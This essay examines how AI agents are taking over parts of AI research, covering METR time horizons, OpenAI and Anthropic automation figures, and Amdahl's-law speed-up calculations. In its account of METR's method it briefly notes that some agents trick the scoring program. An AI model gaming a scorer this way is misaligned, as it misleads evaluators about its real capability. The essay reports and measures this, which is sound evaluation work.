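# How the human role in research changes as AI systems work for longer, and what automated researchers would need

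## What research consists of and how long AI systems can work on it

Research means finding out something nobody yet knows and showing others that the answer is correct. For decades, computers helped mainly with calculation, while people chose the question, set up the work and judged the results. That division has begun to shift. AI companies now build agents, which are AI models that act in a loop, using tools such as code, web search or instruments, until they finish a task or someone stops them. An agent can read a paper, write and run a program to test the paper's claim, look at the output and try again. Some companies are also working towards an automated researcher, a system that would carry a project from question to checked result with little or no human direction.

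Suppose an agent can work for days without help. To work out which parts of a scientist's job it takes over, we need to list what the job contains and be careful about what the "days" measure.

### The parts of a research project

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. For the United States, they can use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its descriptions are broad. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything they do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, proposes a more detailed list for the development of new models inside a leading AI company. It has over sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

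In a small project, a team might want to know whether a language model learns arithmetic better from worked solutions than from bare answers. The first step is *deciding* whether this question deserves a week and a share of the computing budget when ten others are waiting. *Designing* means planning the experiment. The team will train two copies of a small model, one on each kind of text, test both on problems that neither has seen, and repeat the comparison a few times to reduce the effect of chance. *Building* means writing the code that generates the texts, trains the models, and tests them. *Running* means launching the training jobs, watching for any that stall, and restarting them.

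When the results come in, the model with the worked solutions scores higher. *Analyzing* means asking why. Worked solutions are longer than bare answers, so that model was also given more text, and the extra length may explain its higher score. To check, the team goes back and designs a third version, with longer text but no steps. *Communicating* means writing up the result and advising colleagues on what to do with it.

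Epoch AI splits a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This matters because agents can be much better at one part of a task than another, as they are when running an experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, reports an estimated success rate for agents working alone of 79% at monitoring training runs and only 35% at launching them.

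For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and arrived at a similar division of the work. The interviewees expected coding and debugging to be automated first, and forming hypotheses and interpreting results to take longer. Later results fit that order less neatly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure between August and October 2026. These analytical tasks may, however, be more routine than explaining a surprising result.

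### Automation levels

For each task on its list Epoch AI also rates how much of the work current AI does, on a scale from 0 to 5. In the arithmetic project the levels might look like this:

| Level | What AI does | In the arithmetic project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The team picks its question over lunch, without consulting a model |
| 1 | Marginal help: a lookup, some brainstorming, polish | A model tracks down a half-remembered paper |
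| 2 | Assists: a real speed-up, but a person drives and reviews everything | An engineer writes the training program with a model's suggestions and checks each one |
| 3 | Collaborates: large chunks under close direction | An agent writes the text generator and then the test, on separate instructions; the engineer fits them together |
| 4 | Leads: most of the task from a high-level request | Asked to compare the two kinds of text, an agent trains both models and drafts the comparison; a researcher corrects it once and approves it |
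| 5 | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent watches the training jobs all week and restarts the failures |

The ratings are the judgement of Epoch AI's own researchers, who call the exercise "quite subjective". The difference between a 3 and a 4 is especially unclear because it depends on how closely a person directed the work, which two observers of the same week could judge differently. The list also reflects how people do research today. Epoch AI notes that agents that pass results to each other directly may never need a summary memo, so that task could disappear without being automated. The list covers research done on computers, so a chemist would have to add the handling of samples and instruments.

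### How METR estimates a time horizon

Automation levels describe who does the work, while the other common measure, the time horizon, expresses the work's difficulty in hours. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

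METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the longer tasks, according to emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

Next, METR times people doing the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and try to finish as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.

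METR then runs each model six times on every task inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to work with. Reviewers check suspicious runs for agents that tricked the scoring program, since counting those runs as successes would inflate the horizon. The choice of scaffold can also affect the result. When METR (2026) moved to new testing software in January, the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the same tasks, and METR suspects that o3 had performed slightly better with the old scaffold.

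Last comes the curve. Models succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline, which one can write as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the rate is one half, whatever the value of b. If b were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on two thirds of one-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is always shorter.

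The smooth curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. METR tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the range around its horizon as METR then estimated it. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing a two-hour task is therefore not always close to 50%, and depends a lot on the task.

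### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the Claude models from Anthropic.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
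| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Measured by May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR published the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. Those for the newest of these models may be slightly too high, because METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's chart in April.

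From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in roughly three years. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. In METR's January analysis, it was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR revised its task collection that month, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

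METR has too few hard tasks to measure the models at the top of the table well. It needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that the model passes, and the newest models pass nearly all of them. Of the 228 tasks in the January collection, 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

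METR has since extended the set in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This latest estimate is second-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are again partly estimates.

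*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. It reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

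Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this reading, part of the early growth in horizons after GPT-4 required little improvement in the systems, and the later growth to horizons of hours required more.

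### What the hours leave out

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. An agent can also run for a very long time on easy work. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, an agent that spends a weekend trying five hundred settings for the arithmetic project may have done nothing harder than a task that takes a person half an hour.

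Time horizons also depend on whose hours are measured. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project would often finish sooner. This helps explain why the benchmark showed a much longer horizon in autumn 2026 than OpenAI's own research tasks did. In October, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. They therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of somewhere near three hours, while the benchmark put that point at a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times, which would account for much of the gap. He argues that it does not account for all of it, especially at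 higher success rates, and that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real research.

Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with weaker data than METR's own. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The horizon in biology therefore can't be inferred from a 16-hour horizon in software.

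Even software jobs are messier than METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since OpenAI's figures for real research tasks rose over the same months as the benchmark results. The upward trend seems to carry over to the workplace, but the task lengths in hours measured on the benchmark do not.

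Compared with Epoch AI's six categories, these tasks leave out deciding what is worth doing and what a good result looks like. Someone has already made those decisions before an agent receives a task, and the agent never has to drop the question for a better one. Its work is mostly building and running, with some design and analysis.

### Scored problems and open-ended projects

Much of the evidence about automated research depends on how success is judged. A scored problem has a fixed test or metric that can measure success automatically, whereas an open-ended project also requires researchers to decide what would count as an answer.

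The NanoGPT speedrun is a nearly pure example of a scored problem. It is a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time on standard hardware, and contestants may change only the training method. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Entries are judged by training time, so there is no debate about which is better. The problem is still hard. METR estimated that each one per cent gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, and the contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

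The arithmetic project can be posed as a scored problem or an open-ended one. Finding out which of two training texts gives the higher score on a particular test is a scored problem, and an agent could work on it all night. Whether worked solutions teach a model arithmetic is an open-ended question, because someone has to decide what would count as learning arithmetic and whether the test measures it. A model that has memorised common sums, for example, might score well without having learned much. Whoever turns the open question into the scored one has already done a good part of the research, so it matters who wrote the test when a company reports that its agent solved a research problem.

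The way companies train models widens the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so there must be a way to decide which attempts earn one. A program can do that in coding and mathematics. But the reward for choosing a new research direction is ill-defined or arrives years late, as Newsroom America notes in its summary of MIT Technology Review's report on METR's November update.

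METR tested that weaker side directly in its update. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Usefulness to METR's own staff is a demanding and somewhat personal standard, but people who know the field judge most open-ended work in the same way. Human judging is also slow. With automatic scoring, METR can in theory put a new model through about a thousand runs in a day, whereas someone has to read each evaluation design.

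## Measuring how much research AI systems already do

METR sets its own tasks, but AI companies can also study their researchers' daily work, and two of them published figures on it in September 2026. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and Anthropic reported that its Claude models now lead 26% of the company's AI research and development. Both companies based their claims on internal records that few outsiders can see, and they counted different things.

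Most figures of this sort belong to one of four kinds. For the arithmetic project, they might look like this:

| Measure | What the company counts | In the arithmetic project | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Agent hours, spending, experiments | Agents ran for 40 hours and trained 60 small models | Whether the work was any use |
| Output | Lines of code, fixes, documents | An agent wrote 900 of the 1,000 lines of code | Whether the project needed those lines, and all the work that isn't code |
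| Task success | Tasks that agents complete | Agents completed seven of the ten tasks they received | The tasks that nobody gave them and, often, the help they had |
| Share led by AI | Work that AI mostly does from a high-level request | An agent led three of the six steps | How much depends on the other three |

All four rows could describe the same week. A researcher might still have chosen the question, noticed that one text was longer than the other, and decided what to believe.

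### Agent hours, spending and experiments

OpenAI calculates that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked. A workday here is eight hours, so the mid-August figure is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running around the clock.

Agent hours convert poorly into human effort. Eight hours of agent time counts as one workday whether the agent watches a training job or writes a program that would have taken a person a week. OpenAI's "researchers" also include managers and people who build infrastructure. Anthropic has a similar figure with similar limits. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

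Some researchers use agents far more than others. At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The 90th percentile was more than $7,000 a day, so a total for the whole organisation mostly reflects its heaviest users.

OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments too. The number per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in August 2026 it reached its highest level in records going back to January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and more computing power lets researchers run more experiments even without agents.

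Total computing use can also stay level while the research changes a good deal. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop, so it would have been hard to tell from the total alone that researchers had moved much of their work to other models.

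A breakdown of the agents' work is more useful than the totals. OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that its coding agents produced. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. Token counts understate planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the program to test it may take thousands of lines. Even so, the breakdown fits OpenAI's description of the work, in which people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

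Some of the most convincing evidence is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Office hours attendance is a better sign than a count of agent hours because nobody has much reason to inflate or depress it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses Claude, an employee describes the same change there, with some regret at losing the small favours colleagues used to do for each other.

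### Code

Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the shared codebase that the company's products and research run on. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative, because the company can't trace every line to its author and other programs automatically generated some of the rest.

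The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the 2024 amount. If Claude wrote 90%, the remainder is 0.8 times the 2024 amount. So the code that Claude did not write may have shrunk only a little, or not at all, and much of Claude's code may be additional to what Anthropic produced before. The rise in Claude's share from almost nothing to 80% therefore does not mean that AI took over 80% of what engineers used to do.

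Some of the additional code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the company did not save four years of labor.

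Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. An October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar argument. Its author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. The models have improved since then. Many Anthropic staff who thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 now think it is about as good, though staff don't all agree.

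### Success on real tasks

A success rate is closer to what we want to know, because it depends on whether the agent did what the researcher asked. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether each task in its researchers' sessions succeeded. It also groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose, including on longer tasks. But in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person corrected or redirected the agent, or took over from it, at least once.

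Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally be two to three days of work.

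Anthropic's and OpenAI's success rates are not comparable. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which a person stepped in. Suppose agents complete 50 of 100 long tasks, and a person steps in to correct them in 30 of those 50. The success rate is 50% by OpenAI's rule and 20% by Anthropic's. OpenAI also groups tasks by length, while Anthropic groups them by how open-ended they are.

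Both companies rely on an AI judge, which at Anthropic is Claude. The judge's assessment is based only on the session, so it misses mistakes discovered weeks later. It may also fail to distinguish sessions where the researcher got the right answer from those where the researcher accepted a wrong one without comment. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these probably include many of the more open-ended ones.

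Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and this can distort the success rate. If they assign harder tasks as the models improve, the rate will understate the progress. It will overstate how well agents would do the whole job if researchers don't hand over the tasks that agents usually fail. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move its success rates in the short term.

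OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern is also a claim about task success. The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out clearly specified research work while people direct it, even when the same work would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. OpenAI set this goal in autumn 2025 and, as Fortune (2026) notes, used its own metrics to judge whether it had succeeded. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much direction the system may need. OpenAI could therefore declare the goal met in September, even though in October its agents, working alone, still failed more than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI also hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028, which is a much more demanding goal.

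Some critics have drawn a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he doubts that this will soon lead to runaway progress. One of his reasons, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. That was a fair description in September, but the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so the chunks are getting longer. Also, a researcher who steps in once during an eight-hour task has still handed most of it to the agents.

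### Anthropic's automation index

Task success covers only the work that researchers give to agents. With its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic tries to measure automation across all of its AI research and development, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company calls the index a prototype and based it on internal records such as Slack messages. In August 2026, Claude was at level 4, where AI leads and a person supervises, for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

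The 90% of work that Claude collaborates on includes the 26% it leads, though news reports can make this easy to miss. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, as if these were separate amounts. Subtracting the 26% from the 90% leaves roughly two thirds of the work at level 3, under close human direction, which is the most common arrangement at Anthropic.

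The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how much the work changed. Suppose an engineer used to give an agent three separate instructions to build a test, and now gives one and corrects the result. The agent has improved only somewhat, but the whole task has moved from level 3 to level 4 and now counts as work that AI leads. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up at about the same time. Epoch AI's own researchers find it hard to distinguish level 3 from level 4.

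Any such percentage depends on how we weight the tasks. In the arithmetic project, the programming might take three days and the decision to start the project might take an hour. If we weight tasks by time, an agent that leads the programming counts as leading nearly the whole project, even though a bad decision in that first hour would waste all three days.

Anthropic says it rated the work with its own models. A model can go through far more records than a person could, but its rating covers only what people wrote down. If a researcher tells a colleague in person that the agent has the wrong idea, Slack has no record of it. The model also has to apply the same standard to February and August, or part of the measured rise will come from a change in the standard. An outsider could test this by rating a sample of the same work by hand. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations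 and, according to Ghaffary, to give them access comparable to its own employees'.

### Asking the researchers

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should exclude extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR found that programmers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

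A smaller Anthropic survey probably erred in the other direction, by underestimating Claude Opus 4.6. For its February 2026 risk report, the company asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Their answers were Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons why the survey could have underestimated the model.

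The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined in the survey as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer. The survey began with a statement that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, one of them had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in the first version of its review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring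 answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and the option to answer with any percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the model was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because, months after the model's release, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of research. METR also criticised the question itself, because AI progress could speed up enormously without research being completely automated, if agents did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction.

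### How much faster research is going

None of these measures gives the speed of research directly, and timing individual tasks no longer works well either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes is a poor guide to how much a developer gets done.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and calculated what it would imply for a researcher's total output. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025. Anthropic's warning about its own figure casts doubt on that assumption, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

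Anthropic's own estimate for the summer was lower. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Five months earlier, its researchers' median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their own output. Even if that estimate was right, the company's research as a whole would speed up by less, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power and for colleagues to review their code.

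Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that in November Anthropic acknowledged its pace of AI progress could be twice that of 2024–2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict the August report, in which Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, not with its own past pace. A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers.

METR tried to separate these causes in a report on Anthropic's internal progress, which Noahpinion quotes. It concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and it guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). So Anthropic could have doubled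 its pace while AI's own contribution was less than a doubling, as the company believed in August.

The 80% is a guess, however, and METR worked from data that are not public and from Anthropic's own index of AI capability. Naam, who in September saw no acceleration in AI progress, did not have those data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that people who changed their forecasts because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were describing their own pace. That would have meant putting a lot of trust in figures that outsiders could not check. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR's access to Anthropic is an improvement, but it has limits. Although Anthropic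 made no redactions to METR's review of the February risk report, it had the right to veto publication.

The evidence is strongest on how people and agents divide the work. At both companies, agents now do much of the coding, and at OpenAI they increasingly monitor training runs and fix technical problems, while people choose the direction and often step in during longer tasks. The effect on speed is less certain. For Anthropic, somewhat less than a doubling of speed is consistent with both its August statement and METR's later guess, and no comparable estimate exists for OpenAI. People set the goals for the work behind the 26% and 80% figures and supervised much of it, so neither figure is the share of researchers a company could do without.

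## Calculating the speed-up when some steps still need people

Agents can write most of a company's code without doubling the speed of its research, because research also includes steps that agents don't speed up. As the other steps get shorter, these take up a larger share of the total time.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors, since some parts of a program have to run one after another. Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

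speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps that agents take over, and s is how many times faster the agents do them. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours. Agents then do the work that filled 80 of those hours, ten times as fast, so p is 0.8 and s is 10. The agents need 8 hours and the researcher still needs 20, so the project takes 28 hours and is 3.6 times as fast. The researcher's steps rise from 20% of the total time to 71%. Even if the agents finished instantly, the project would take 20 hours, so faster agents alone can't make it more than 5 times as fast.

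The researcher probably also has to check what the agents did. With 10 hours of review, the project takes 38 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.6 times. The table also includes two ways to improve on that.

| Arrangement | Agents' hours | People's hours | Total | Speed-up | Limit with instant agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | – |
| Agents take 80 hours of work, ten times faster | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 | 5 |
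| The same, with 10 hours of review | 8 | 30 | 38 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| With review, agents twenty times faster | 4 | 30 | 34 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| With review, agents take 90 hours of work, ten times faster | 9 | 20 | 29 | 3.4 | 5 |

Doubling the agents' speed saves 4 hours, while handing them another 10 hours of work saves 9, provided that review takes no longer. Even halving the review time would save more than doubling the agents' speed would.

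In the formula, p is the share of hours that the agents' steps took before the agents arrived. If p is measured afterwards, when those steps take 8 hours of 28, or 29%, the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.3 times instead of the correct 3.6. Counting tasks instead of hours can also give the wrong p, because if an agent can do eight of a project's ten tasks, those may be the eight shortest.

### What the formula leaves out

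Amdahl's law gives the time to finish one project, but the researcher can work on other projects while the agents run. Without review, each project needs 20 hours of the researcher's time instead of 100, so one person could in principle complete five projects in the time that one used to take. This would be true even if the agents were no faster than people. Amdahl's law would then give no speed-up, since each project would still take 100 hours from start to finish, but the researcher could have five under way at once. With 10 hours of review, each project needs 30 hours of the researcher's time, and the number falls to 3.3. In practice it would be lower still, because switching between projects takes time and a person keeping track of several may check each one less carefully.

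Running five projects at once helps a laboratory with a long list of independent questions, but it helps less if the team can't choose its next experiment until it has the result of the last one.

People can also drop steps. If 4 of the researcher's 20 hours went to progress reports for colleagues who can now ask an agent instead, dropping the reports would shorten the project from 28 hours to 24. Doubling the agents' speed would save the same amount of time.

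When projects take fewer human hours, more of them are worth starting. A study worth 50 hours of a researcher's time is not worth doing if it takes 100 hours, but it is if it takes 20. Anthropic's 800 automated fixes were additional work of this kind. But a laboratory that passed over a study when it would have taken 100 hours presumably valued it at less than that, so counting it as equal to the older projects exaggerates the gain. Someone also has to interpret the extra studies' results, which adds to the human hours.

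### Complements, substitutes and the weakest task

Economists generalize this calculation with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1. Two people looking for errors in the same program are close to this, because one can cover for the other. Inputs are complements when the elasticity is below 1, as with designing an experiment and running it, because ten extra runs do little for a badly designed experiment. When the elasticity is zero, the weakest task alone determines the output.

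Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI multiplies the output of one task by 1,000. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, the project's output is the ordinary average of the two, which rises to about 500. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output rises to about 32. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean and only doubles. Amdahl's law is this harmonic case, which is why it has a ceiling. At an elasticity of zero, output doesn't rise at all.

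In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply this to whole economies. They start from Baumol's "cost disease", the observation that activities whose productivity barely improves take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The 100-hour project shows the same effect on a small scale, since the researcher's share of the time rose from 20% to 71% although the researcher's work hadn't changed.

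Benjamin Jones later modelled research itself in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He considers a laboratory with a fixed budget that spends two thirds of it on people and one third on machines and other non-labour inputs, roughly the division in American and OECD statistics. If the non-labour inputs became infinitely productive and the elasticity were 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5, but the laboratory could also spend the money it saved on those inputs on 1.5 times as much human work, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

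But much of that third pays for microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which better software does not replace. If AI can perform only half of the machine tasks, the gain from infinitely good AI falls to a factor of 1.44.

Progress speeds up far more when AI takes over tasks that people do now than when it gets better at tasks it already does. Benjamin Jones calculates that infinitely productive machines would speed up progress by at most 4 times if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times if they took over 90%. In his model, however intelligent the machines are, progress can't speed up tenfold until they do about half of what human researchers do today. Once they do 80%, they need to be only ten times as productive as current machines to reach that speed-up. A laboratory may therefore gain more from an agent that can handle one more kind of task than from a large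 improvement at tasks that agents already do well.

The figure of 225 generously assumes that people are equally productive at every task, so the laboratory can move all its former programmers to the tenth of the work that remains. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, has a setting for how easily people can change tasks. The tasks that AI hasn't automated hold back growth much more when people can't move at all than when they can move freely. A research group is probably somewhere in between, since a good engineer can learn to choose questions but may take years to do it well.

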